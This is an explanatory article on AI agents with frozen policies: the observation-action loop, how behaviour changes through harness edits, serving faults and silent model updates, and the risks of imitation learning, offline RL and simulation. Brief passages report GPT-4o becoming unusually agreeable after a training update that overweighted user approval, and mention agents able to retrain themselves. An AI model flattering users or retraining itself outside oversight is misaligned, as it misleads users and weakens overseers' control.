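# Agents with a fixed policy: how they sense, decide and act, and what follows from freezing them after deployment

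## The sense, decide and act loop

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly receives observations from an environment and chooses actions that affect it. Examples include a thermostat, a warehouse robot, a program that screens card payments and a language model that operates a web browser. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. Many agents learn their policy in training that ends before they are deployed. The policy is then frozen, meaning that it stays the same until someone installs a new version. The agent keeps sensing and acting while the world around it changes, so it has to handle new conditions with a policy that was fixed earlier.

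A clock is about the simplest case. *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, treats it as an agent that receives no observations and moves its hands in the same way whatever happens outside. If the owner flies with it from California to Australia, it shows the wrong time. The chapter does not count this as irrational, because the clock cannot detect the journey. An agent with sensors can do better, since each action can depend on what it has just observed.

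### One cycle of the loop

*Agents and Environments*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the example of a program that buys toilet paper for a household. The environment's state is everything about the world at a given moment that affects what happens next, such as the rolls in the cupboard, the prices in the shops and the shops' stocks. The agent receives an observation of only part of that state, namely today's price and the number of rolls at home. The policy then selects an action. In the textbook, the program orders four dozen rolls if fewer than five dozen remain and the price is below 90% of its average over the last 20 days. Otherwise, it orders one dozen if fewer than a dozen remain, and nothing if there are more. The environment then changes, partly because of the order and partly because the family uses paper and the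 shop revises its prices. The next day, the agent receives a new observation and the cycle repeats.

An action may not have its intended effect. The program may order 12 rolls at $2.10 and get none because the shop has run out or the price has changed. The next count of the cupboard shows what arrived.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the mathematical form of this loop. Three functions describe the environment:

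- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the agent then receives observation o.
- R(s, a) is the expected reward, a number that expresses how good the immediate result of the action is.

The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time. A common convention multiplies the reward received t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less and the total stays finite.

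Because an observation shows only part of the state, the agent often needs its history, meaning every observation so far and every earlier action. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal and the other three look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot west. At either end, a move into the wall leaves it where it was. The robot starts in one of the three non-goal squares, each equally likely. Suppose it moves east and does not see the goal. After the move but before the observation, the chances of its being in squares one to four were about 7%, 30%, 33% and 30%. The observation rules out the third square, and rescaling the other chances to add up to 100% gives 10%, 45%, 0% and 45%. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the chance that it is in the fourth square rises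 to about 74%.

The robot has received the same observation twice, but turning back west makes much more sense after the second. These running probabilities are an example of internal state, which is whatever an agent carries from one step to the next. They change at every step, while the rules for updating them and acting on them stay the same.

### The policy in symbols

A single line expresses the decision step:

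a ~ π_θ(· | h)

In a ~ π_θ(· | h), a is the action, h is the history, and π is the policy. The subscript θ stands for the policy's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers learned in training. The vertical bar means "given" and the dot stands for every possible action, so π_θ(· | h) is the list of probabilities that the policy assigns to the actions given the history. These probabilities add up to one. The sign ~ means that the agent draws its action at random according to them. A policy with no randomness is the special case in which one action has probability one.

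Choosing actions at random can help an agent. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* describes a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, with a dirt sensor but no way to tell which square it is in. If its rule is to go left whenever its square is clean, a robot that starts in the left-hand square never leaves it. If it flips a coin to choose between left and right instead, it reaches the other square in two steps on average.

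The parameters matter because nobody can write out a capable agent's policy case by case. A table with one row for each possible history would work in principle, but for chess Russell and Norvig put its size at about 35^100 rows. A learned policy replaces the table with a program that computes each response using a manageable set of numbers, θ. Changing θ can therefore alter the responses to many histories at once, including ones nobody considered when making the change.

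The same line describes agents built on large language models. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of such agents, describes a loop in which the action depends on the current observation and what the agent retrieves from its memory, which together stand in for h. The model, π_θ, proposes an action, such as a search or a command to run. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its instructions, memory and tools. Other software checks the proposed action against rules about format and permissions, and a tool carries it out. The environment and the memory then update before the next step, but θ stays the same.

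### Training and deployment

Training sets θ. According to *Learning Issues*, any learning problem involves a task to improve, data to learn from and a measure of improvement. For an agent, the data may be records of past decisions, demonstrations by people or runs in a simulator. Offline training is all training before deployment, the period in which the policy makes decisions with real consequences.

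"Offline" can describe an agent's reasoning as well as its training, and the two uses are easy to confuse. *Interaction*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, distinguishes offline reasoning, in which an agent works out what to do before it interacts with the environment, from online reasoning, in which it has to work this out while events proceed. A chess program that finished all its offline training a year ago still reasons online if it searches through thousands of positions before each move.

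In theory, freezing an optimal policy loses no expected reward under certain conditions. Kaelbling and colleagues call a policy stationary if its choice depends only on the state and not on the time. They report a theorem by Howard that some stationary policy is optimal from every starting state if the agent can see the full state and aims to maximize discounted reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent always has the same expected time ahead of it, so it has no reason to switch strategy as time passes. An agent that knows it is on its last step does have a reason, because its actions can no longer lead to later rewards.

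However, the theorem depends on T and R staying the same. Drift, which is change over time in the situations an agent meets or in what the right action is, breaks that assumption. The theorem is also about the best policy, and training may have found a worse one.

### Kinds of agent

Russell and Norvig classify agents by what happens between observation and action. A simple reflex agent applies condition-action rules to the current observation alone. For example, a driving agent might brake whenever the car in front shows its brake lights. The designer has worked out the right response in advance, and the rule succeeds only where a single observation contains everything the decision needs. Russell and Norvig point out that one camera image does not always distinguish brake lights from tail lights on older cars.

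A model-based agent deals with this by keeping internal state. For the brake lights, storing the previous camera frame is enough, because the agent can then detect two red lights coming on together. To keep its state current, the agent needs a model of how the world changes on its own and how the agent's actions affect it.

Planning agents use a model to compare the likely results of several actions, then pick one that leads to a goal or, in the more general version, one with the highest expected utility. Utility is a score for how desirable an outcome is, and expected utility is the average of those scores weighted by the probability of each outcome. Russell and Norvig consider planners more flexible than reflex agents. When it starts to rain, a planner driving a car can revise its estimate of how well the brakes work, and all the relevant behavior adjusts, whereas a designer would have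 to rewrite many of a reflex agent's rules. A frozen planner can still make this adjustment if its model already connects rain with braking distance, but if the brakes wear out in a way that the model leaves out, it will keep planning with incorrect estimates.

Any of these designs can become a learning agent, which the later edition of *Intelligent Agents* divides into four parts. The performance element, which is the whole agent in the rest of the chapter, chooses the actions. The critic compares results with a fixed standard of performance. The learning element uses that comparison to modify the performance element, and the problem generator suggests experiments from which the agent might learn something new. In these terms, offline training runs the learning element before deployment, and a frozen agent runs only the performance element after it.

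Roboticists have a related disagreement about how to organize the path from sensor to motor. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, describes the sense-plan-act design that dominated until the mid-1980s, in which one system turns raw sensor data into a model of the world, a second makes a plan and a third executes it. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, objected that designers have to build every part of this sequence before the robot can run at all, and that changing one part can force changes in the parts next to it.

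Brooks divided the work by behavior instead. The lowest layer avoids contact with objects. The next makes the robot wander without hitting things, and another directs it toward distant places that look reachable. Higher layers, some still only planned, would build maps and reason about objects. Each layer connects sensing to action in its own way, and a higher layer can suppress a lower one's signals and substitute its own. If a higher layer doesn't produce an answer in time, the lower layers still keep the robot from hitting things.

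The disagreement was about architecture, not learning, and a designer can freeze a policy of either type. Brooks made this a rule for the bottom layer, which the builders debug thoroughly and then never alter. He also argued that complex behavior may be just "the reflection of a complex environment". A robot with a few fixed rules can take a different path through a cluttered room every day, so varied behavior isn't evidence that an agent is learning.

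### Two things called feedback

Engineers use the word "feedback" for two processes, and a frozen agent is defined by having only the first. In the first, the agent acts, the environment changes, and a new observation influences the next action. Brooks uses this sense when he writes of closing the feedback loop through the environment. In the second, information about how good an action was changes the policy itself, so that the agent would respond differently to the same history in future.

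At each step, the history grows from h to (h, a, o′), where o′ is the new observation, and the next action depends on this longer history. The parameters θ stay fixed. A continual learner keeps changing its policy from experience during deployment, so its θ changes as well.

*Intelligent Agents* gives the example of the female sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to her burrow, checks inside, and comes out to pull the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back and continues the plan from there, even after dozens of such interventions. She responds to what she observes, since she retrieves the caterpillar each time, but she never changes the plan in response to its repeated failure.

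Outcome feedback also requires a standard of performance, which observation alone does not supply. A chess program can observe that it has checkmated its opponent, but only the standard marks this as a good result. This is why the learning agent has a critic. The two processes are harder to separate in agents with memory, where a record of a bad outcome can become part of h and change later actions while θ stays fixed.

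### An example: screening payments

In an invented example, a company screens 10,000 card payments a day. For each one, an agent observes a risk signal, high or low, and either blocks the payment or allows it. It cannot see whether the payment is fraudulent. On a typical day, 500 payments carry a high signal, and 60 of them are fraud. The other 9,500 carry a low signal, and 40 of them are fraud. Missing a fraud costs the company 100, and blocking a good payment costs it 5. Correct decisions cost nothing, and the reward is the negative of the cost.

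The policy needs only two parameters: θ_high, the probability of blocking a payment with a high signal, and θ_low, the same for a low signal. Raising θ_high from 0 to 1 stops 60 frauds, which saves 6,000, and blocks 440 good payments, which costs 2,200. The net saving is 3,800 a day. Raising θ_low from 0 to 1 stops 40 frauds, which saves 4,000, but it also blocks 9,460 good payments at a cost of 47,300, for a net loss of 43,300. Since allowing everything would cost 10,000 a day (100 frauds at 100 each), the expected daily cost of any setting is:

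cost = 10,000 − 3,800 × θ_high + 43,300 × θ_low

A training algorithm adjusts the two parameters to reduce this cost, using past payments whose true status the company has since learned. It will push θ_high to 1 and θ_low to 0, which gives the policy "block high, allow low".

| Policy | Cost of blocked good payments | Cost of missed fraud | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
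| Block everything | 49,500 | 0 | 49,500 |
| Block high, allow low | 2,200 | 4,000 | 6,200 |
| Allow high, block low | 47,300 | 6,000 | 53,300 |

The best policy still lets 40 frauds through every day. *Intelligent Agents* distinguishes rationality, which maximizes expected performance, from perfection, which maximizes actual performance. No policy that receives only a two-valued signal can have an expected cost below 6,200.

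Comparing the two actions for a single payment gives the same answer. If the payment has probability p of being fraudulent, allowing it has an expected cost of 100p and blocking it has an expected cost of 5(1 − p). Blocking is cheaper when 100p > 5(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 5/105. The break-even fraud rate is therefore about 4.8%. It is this low because a missed fraud costs 20 times as much as a wrongly blocked payment.

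The fraud rate is 12% (60/500) among high-signal payments, so the agent should block them, and about 0.4% (40/9,500) among low-signal payments, so it should allow them. If the two costs stay the same, "block high, allow low" remains the cheapest policy as long as the high-signal fraud rate is above 4.8% and the low-signal rate is below it.

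## What is fixed in a frozen agent and what still changes

People call an agent "frozen" when any of four different things stays the same:

- Its parameters, θ, keep the values they had at the end of training.
- Its mapping from history to action is fixed, so the same history h always gives the same probabilities over actions.
- The whole system is fixed, including the model, its instructions, its tools and the software that runs it.
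- Its behavior is fixed, so it keeps doing the same things in practice.

A frozen policy has fixed parameters by definition, but the agent's behavior can still change, even if the mapping and the system are also fixed. On a typical day, the payment-screening agent with the policy "block high, allow low" blocks 500 of 10,000 payments. If 800 payments carry a high signal the next day, it blocks 800, although nobody has changed the agent.

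Fixed parameters do not guarantee a fixed mapping either. Suppose the agent receives a risk score from 0 to 100, and a line of code labels every score above 70 as high. If an engineer lowers the cutoff to 60, the agent will block some payments it would have allowed before, even though θ_high and θ_low are still 1 and 0.

Agents built on language models have many more parts that can vary. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* how picking a slightly different token can lead to a different action. Given the same message about a refund, a customer-support agent might ask a question in one run, look up the account in another and recommend passing the case to a human in a third.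 To replay a run exactly, an engineer would have to fix the model, the text it receives, the random numbers and the numerical details of the computation. The engineer would also need a recording of every tool's output, because a webpage can change or a database can time out.

### Hard cases

A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20°C and off above it has fixed parameters, a fixed mapping and a fixed system, but it still runs the heating for longer in January than in May. If the owner turns the dial to 22°C, we can treat the dial as a parameter and say that the policy has changed. It is also accurate to treat the dial as something the thermostat observes and say that the same policy has received a new input.

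A game-playing program that searches through possible continuations before each move is another hard case. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) lists AlphaGo, which searched in this way, among the systems that developers trained extensively and then held fixed. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of computation from learning by whether anything persists. A search can improve the answer to one query, but it usually leaves the system unchanged afterwards. A longer search can lead to a different move in the same position, so if the program has a time limit, a faster computer can change its mapping from history to action while θ stays the same.

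OpenAI's robot hand from 2019, which manipulated a Rubik's cube, is a harder case because it adapted as it went along. OpenAI trained the policy in simulations that varied friction and other physical properties at random. The policy was a recurrent network, a type of neural network with internal state, m:

m_next = f_θ(m, a, o′)

Here f_θ is the network's rule for updating m. If the cube slips more than expected, m changes, and the hand can move differently a moment later. In effect, θ contains a procedure for estimating friction, and m contains the current estimate. Because θ never changes, the estimate is lost when m resets.

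A language model that writes notes in a file and reads them later is similar, except that the notes can last for months. Its parameters are fixed, and so is its mapping if the file counts as part of h. If the file counts as part of the system instead, the system changes with every note. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) handles such cases by classifying what a change affects separately from how long it lasts. Text added to a single request and text kept permanently in an agent's configuration both reach the model as context, but only the permanent text affects later requests.

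Some agents may have permission to retrain their own model. SecurityWeek reported in September 2026 on the security company Irregular's research into this kind of access. Such an agent's policy stays frozen while the agent gathers data and runs the training job, and a new policy replaces it when the new parameters go into service. If the agent can repeat this whenever it chooses, the whole arrangement is better called a continual learner, even though each version has fixed parameters while it is in use.

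### Every learning algorithm is a fixed function

These cases raise a more general puzzle about how to tell learning from following a fixed rule. A payment agent might learn the true status of recent payments every night and calculate the fraud rate among those with a high signal. The next day, it blocks high-signal payments if the rate is above 4.8%, the break-even point, and allows them otherwise. It always allows low-signal payments. Its θ_high moves between 0 and 1 with experience, so it seems to be learning. However, we could also describe it as always following the same rule, which calculates the rate from the history and compares it with 4.8%.

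The starting parameters and update procedure of any learning algorithm together determine the probability of each action after each possible history. The algorithm as a whole is therefore also a policy, meaning a fixed function from histories to action probabilities.

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, accept this conclusion and see no real distinction between an agent and a policy. They define learning relative to a chosen set of policies, which they call a basis. An agent is searching the basis if, after every history that can occur, it acts as some member of the basis would, though the member may differ from one history to the next:

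λ(h) = σ(h)(h)

In this equation, λ is the agent and σ is its learning rule. After a history h, the rule selects a member of the basis, σ(h), and the agent acts as that member would. The search stops if, after some possible history, the agent acts like a single member forever. If there is no such history, the agent is a continual learner relative to that basis.

Abel and colleagues prove that for any agent there are infinitely many bases that it can be described as searching, even if we exclude those that contain the agent itself. This applies to a thermostat as much as to a neural network. The answer to whether an agent has stopped learning can therefore change with the basis:

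| Agent | Basis | Does the search stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | "Always heat" and "never heat" | No, if the temperature can always cross 20°C again |
| Thermostat | One policy for each dial setting | Yes, from installation |
| Nightly payment agent | "Block high, allow low" and "allow everything" | No, if the fraud rate can always cross 4.8% again |
| Nightly payment agent | Rules that recalculate the fraud rate every night | Yes, from the first day |
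| Robot hand | One policy for each level of friction | No, if the friction can always change again |
| Robot hand | One policy for each setting of θ | Yes, from deployment |

One could object that the definition is empty because it can count a thermostat as never ceasing to learn, which few people would accept. Abel and colleagues reply that designers do not choose a basis arbitrarily. Someone who builds a neural network of a certain size has already chosen a set of policies, one for each setting of the weights, and the training algorithm is the rule for moving between them. Abel and colleagues also conjecture that any definition of continual learning will depend on some such reference set.

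The choice of basis affects whether a fixed policy can be the best one. Abel and colleagues simulated a grid world with ten versions, each with its own walls and rewards. At every step, the world had a 0.1% chance of switching version, and the agent could see its position but not which version was active. The basis consisted of policies that choose actions based only on the current position. None of these can stay optimal, because a switch makes a different policy better. An agent that kept updating its estimates at a constant rate earned more reward on average than one that gradually reduced that rate to zero.

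A larger basis could include policies that use recent history to infer which version is active, as the robot hand infers friction. One of those policies might be optimal without changing its parameters further. The experiment is therefore good evidence against freezing a policy without memory, but weaker evidence against freezing one with memory.

For a frozen policy, the natural basis is the set of all possible settings of θ. The game player, the robot hand and the agent with a notebook have stopped searching this set, but the agent that keeps retraining itself has not. Ordinary retraining by a company's engineers is harder to classify. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining can be a learning rule, but they distinguish an agent that decides when to update from one that relies on people to update it. The retrained system is a continual learner if we count the engineers as part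 of the agent, and otherwise a series of frozen policies.

### Changes in the harness

An agent's behavior often changes because someone edited the software around the model. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its work had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three such edits, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that the model weights were unaffected.

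On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts, from high to medium to reduce long delays. Fortune (2026) reported that the head of Claude Code responded to the criticism by citing this change and a February feature that lets the model decide how much to reason about each task. Anthropic restored the higher setting on April 7.

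Another edit, on March 26, was meant to delete the model's old reasoning only once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working on the task but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed that it forgot things and repeated itself. In the notation used earlier, the bug removed part of h.

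On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. In a broader set of tests run later, the instruction lowered scores on one test by 3%, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

### Faults and rounding in the serving software

The software that runs the model can also change the mapping, even if the instructions and tools stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers that summer. One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem worse,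 and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. If a user's request went to the wrong server, their next request was likely to go there too, so the harm was concentrated on some users.

The other two faults affected how the software selected tokens. One was a configuration error that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. The other was in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this fault, and engineers removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Each fault could make Claude's answers worse without any change to its parameters.

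Answers can vary even when the software has no fault. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to 10^20, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds the numbers for each request. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

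To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the temperature set to zero so that the software always chose the most probable token. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

After Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size did not affect them, all 1,000 answers were the same. The change also made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26. The difference between "Queens" and "New York City" is harmless in a short biography, but an equally small difference in an agent's output could lead to a different search or command.

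### One name, several versions

A developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. This replaces the frozen policy rather than changing it, but users may be unable to tell. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions, while GPT-3.5's accuracy improved.

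*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes a later case that drew more public attention, in which GPT-4o became unusually agreeable in April 2025. OpenAI blamed a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and it reversed the update within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

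In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) call a change a "silent update" if it materially affects what users experience and is not publicly disclosed. The change can be to parameters, safety filters or the routing of requests. They examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API, the interface other programs use to call a model. All nine provided names for specific versions, but only two published a list of which version each general name currently referred to. One general name, deepseek-chat, covered ten releases in 19 months. DeepSeek announced these releases, so they were not silent, but the policy of any agent that called deepseek-chat throughout still changed repeatedly.

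Developers can reduce the problem by using the name of a dated version, but that may not keep the whole system fixed. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names, four of them dated, and kept every setting constant. With each answer, OpenAI returned a code meant to identify the configuration that had produced it. Across 69,600 answers, each name had between 37 and 223 different codes, and the dated names had between 37 and 163. The codes show frequent changes in configuration, but not whether or how much the answers changed. OpenAI has not published exactly what the codes mean.

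*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) has more direct evidence because it tracked the probabilities that the services assigned to tokens. It identified 37 suspected changes across 29 services from seven providers, and 34 of them affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Publishing a model's parameters evidently does not ensure that a company hosting it will keep the service unchanged. For instance, the host may store the parameters at lower precision, meaning with fewer digits, to save memory. Abraham and Bucknall found that only one of seven hosting companies disclosed the precision it used for each model.

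They also found a stronger safeguard at Replicate, which identifies each deployment by a hash, a code calculated from its contents, and keeps older versions available. A developer who records the hash can later check that Replicate is running exactly the same deployment.

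## Why a policy trained offline can fail from its first day

An agent can fail as soon as it is deployed, even if neither it nor the world has changed since training, because its actions affect which situations it meets. Suppose a policy learns to steer from recordings of careful drivers, who rarely leave the center of the lane. If the policy steers slightly too far left, the car reaches a position that the recordings hardly cover, and the next steering decision is more likely to be wrong. The policy has then caused covariate shift, a change in how often each kind of input occurs.

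The payment-screening agent does not have this problem if blocking one payment has no effect on which payment arrives next, because its training data then contain the same mix of payments that it will meet in deployment. The actions of a robot or a car usually do affect what it meets next. Developers can train such an agent offline from demonstrations, from a log of past actions and rewards, or in a simulator, and each method tends to fail differently.

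### Imitation and compounding errors

Behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy to predict an expert's action in each recorded situation. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the policy's errors can compound, making its loss relative to the expert grow with the square of the task's length.

To see why, suppose a task has T steps, and the probability that the policy makes its first mistake at any given step is at most ε. In the worst case, that mistake takes the agent somewhere unfamiliar and every later step goes wrong too. A first mistake at step t then leads to T − t + 1 mistakes in total, including itself. Adding up the possibilities gives:

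expected mistakes ≤ εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the limit is 5.05 mistakes. If the agent corrects each mistake at once and returns to familiar situations, the limit is only εT, or 0.1. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the first limit to 20.1 and the second to 0.2.

Individual runs vary widely around these averages. If the error rate is exactly 0.1% per step until the first mistake, about 90% of 100-step runs contain no mistakes, and the others average about 51. A developer who watches ten test runs has a 37% chance of seeing no mistakes.

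Most tasks fall between the two extremes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes this with a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If a car drifts toward the edge of its lane, the expert can steer it back, so u is small. If it drives off a bridge, u may be as large as T. The paper proves that a policy's extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, not in those the expert reaches.

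The remedy is therefore to train the policy on situations that it reaches itself. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), does this in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns from the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task, and the software records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert states what the right action would have been in each of them.
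4. A new policy learns from all the data so far, and the process returns to step 2.

If the policy drifts to the edge of the lane in one round, the expert supplies the correction and the next policy can learn it. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of no more than uTε plus a constant, where ε is the lowest average error any single policy could achieve across the situations collected. If u stays small, the extra cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². In tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

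Some mistakes are unrecoverable even with DAgger, so the cost can still grow quadratically if u is close to T. DAgger also needs an expert who can judge situations they would never have gotten into, and a place where a half-trained policy can safely make mistakes. Researchers call it an "online" method because the policy interacts with the environment during training, but this training happens before deployment, so developers can freeze the final policy like any other.

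### When the length of the task stops mattering

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain imitation can sometimes avoid quadratic growth without DAgger. The earlier argument keeps ε fixed as the task gets longer, but a longer demonstration also contains more decisions to learn from, so ε may fall.

Foster and colleagues work instead with the chance that the policy and the expert disagree at least once in a whole run. Until they first disagree, both pass through the same situations, so this chance is the same whichever of them is in control. A run in which they disagree can lose at most R, the largest total reward a run can earn. For a deterministic expert, who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

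expected loss ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here |Π| is the number of policies training can choose from, and n is the number of demonstrations. With a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the expected loss is at most 1.4% of R. The task's length does not appear in the formula, although it can affect R and |Π|.

The result requires training with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. It also requires that one of the possible policies match the expert exactly. The policy should use the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do, because separate parameters for each step make ln|Π| grow with T. The table shows how the number of demonstrations needed to keep the loss below a fixed level grows.

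| Expert and policy | Total reward has a fixed limit | Every step can earn up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, shared parameters | No growth with T | Linear |
| Deterministic expert, separate parameters for each step | Linear | Quadratic |
| Expert who chooses partly at random, shared parameters | No growth with T | Quadratic in the worst case |

Foster and colleagues also prove that, with shared parameters and no further assumptions, methods such as DAgger cannot guarantee a better result in general. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beam Rider, the share of possible reward lost did not increase with the length of the run.

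The condition most likely to fail in practice is that some available policy matches the expert exactly. For example, a human driver may slow down on hearing a siren, but if the car has no microphone, no setting of the policy's parameters can reproduce this. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with DAgger may not account for such mismatches. Their result shows that errors need not compound when its conditions hold, but a developer still has to check whether they hold for a particular robot.

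### Overrated actions in logged data

Offline reinforcement learning uses a log of states, actions and rewards to look for a better policy than the one that produced the log. Many methods estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and choose the action with the highest estimate. The log contains evidence only about actions that policy took, so the estimate for any other action is an extrapolation.

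In an invented example, a delivery company's drivers have always used route A. The agent has to estimate the value of three other routes that nobody has tried:

| Route | In the log? | True value | Estimate | Estimate with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | No | 6 | 1 | −2 |
| C | No | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| D | No | 6 | 11 | 8 |

The estimates for the untried routes are right on average, since 1, 6 and 11 average 6. But the agent chooses the highest estimate, so it picks route D, expects 11 and gets 6. It would have done better by copying the drivers. The problem gets worse with more untried actions. If there are 20, each with an independent 10% chance of an estimate above 10, the chance that at least one looks better than route A is 88%.

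The error can also spread to earlier decisions. A common training rule sets the value of an action to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the drive to the depot where these routes begin earns nothing itself. The drive's value should be 0.9 × 10 = 9, but the rule gives 0.9 × 11 = 9.9. The agent may then take a detour to reach the depot. If it could try route D during training, it would soon discover the mistake, but further training on the same log provides no evidence against it.

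*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) counters this by adding a training penalty that lowers the estimates for actions the policy favors and raises them for actions in the log. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the recorded rewards limit how far the estimates for logged actions move, so a well-chosen penalty mostly lowers the others. The last column of the table imitates this by subtracting 3 from the estimate for each untried route, which makes route A the best choice again.

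With a suitable penalty, the estimated value of the policy is provably no higher than its true value, but according to the tutorial, the estimates tend to be much too low. A conservative method therefore protects the agent from actions that turn out worse than expected, but also makes it miss some good ones. If route D were really worth 12, the penalized agent would still choose route A and lose 2 on every trip. Nothing in the log distinguishes this case from the one in the table.

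### The gap between simulation and reality

A simulator lets an agent try any action and experience the consequences of its mistakes, so simulation can fill the gaps left by demonstrations and logs. But the policy learns to succeed in the simulator, which is never an exact copy of the world. Behdin and colleagues note that friction, mass and inertia are hard to model precisely, that rendered images differ from what a camera records, and that real sensors and motors have delays the simulator may not reproduce.

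A hypothetical warehouse robot moves at 2 meters per second. Its stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between wheels and floor, and g is 9.8 meters per second squared. In the simulator, μ is 0.5 and the robot needs 0.41 meters to stop, so the policy learns to brake half a meter from a shelf. On the real floor, μ is 0.3 and the robot needs 0.68 meters, so it hits the first shelf it approaches.

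One solution is system identification, in which engineers measure the real system and adjust the simulator to match. Here they could have the robot brake on the real floor, measure the stopping distance of 0.68 meters, calculate that μ is 0.3 and retrain the policy. This corrects only the properties they think to measure.

Another is domain randomization, which trains the policy in many versions of the simulator with different settings. If μ varies between 0.2 and 0.6, a policy without memory has to brake 1.02 meters from every shelf to be safe on the most slippery floor, which wastes time on less slippery ones. A policy with internal state can do better by estimating the friction as it goes, as OpenAI's robot hand did. Either policy may still fail if real conditions fall outside the training range. On a wet floor with μ = 0.1, the robot would need 2.04 meters to stop.

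Behdin and colleagues object that both methods assume developers can close the gap before deployment. In their example, better techniques reduced the number of real-world samples a robot grasping system needed from 580,000 to 5,000. The system still needed real data, and they use this to argue for learning after deployment.

### A balloon controller trained in simulation

One policy that did transfer controlled balloons for Loon, which was owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and provided internet access from the stratosphere. Bellemare and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2020. The balloons could not propel themselves sideways. To stay within 50 kilometers of a ground station, a balloon had to rise or sink until it found a wind blowing in a useful direction.

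*The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) describes a public simulator of the task that Google released later. The policy receives wind forecasts for different altitudes, corrected with measurements from the balloon, and the uncertainty of each estimate. It also receives information about the balloon itself, such as its battery charge. In the public simulator, these inputs total 1,099 numbers, according to *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022).

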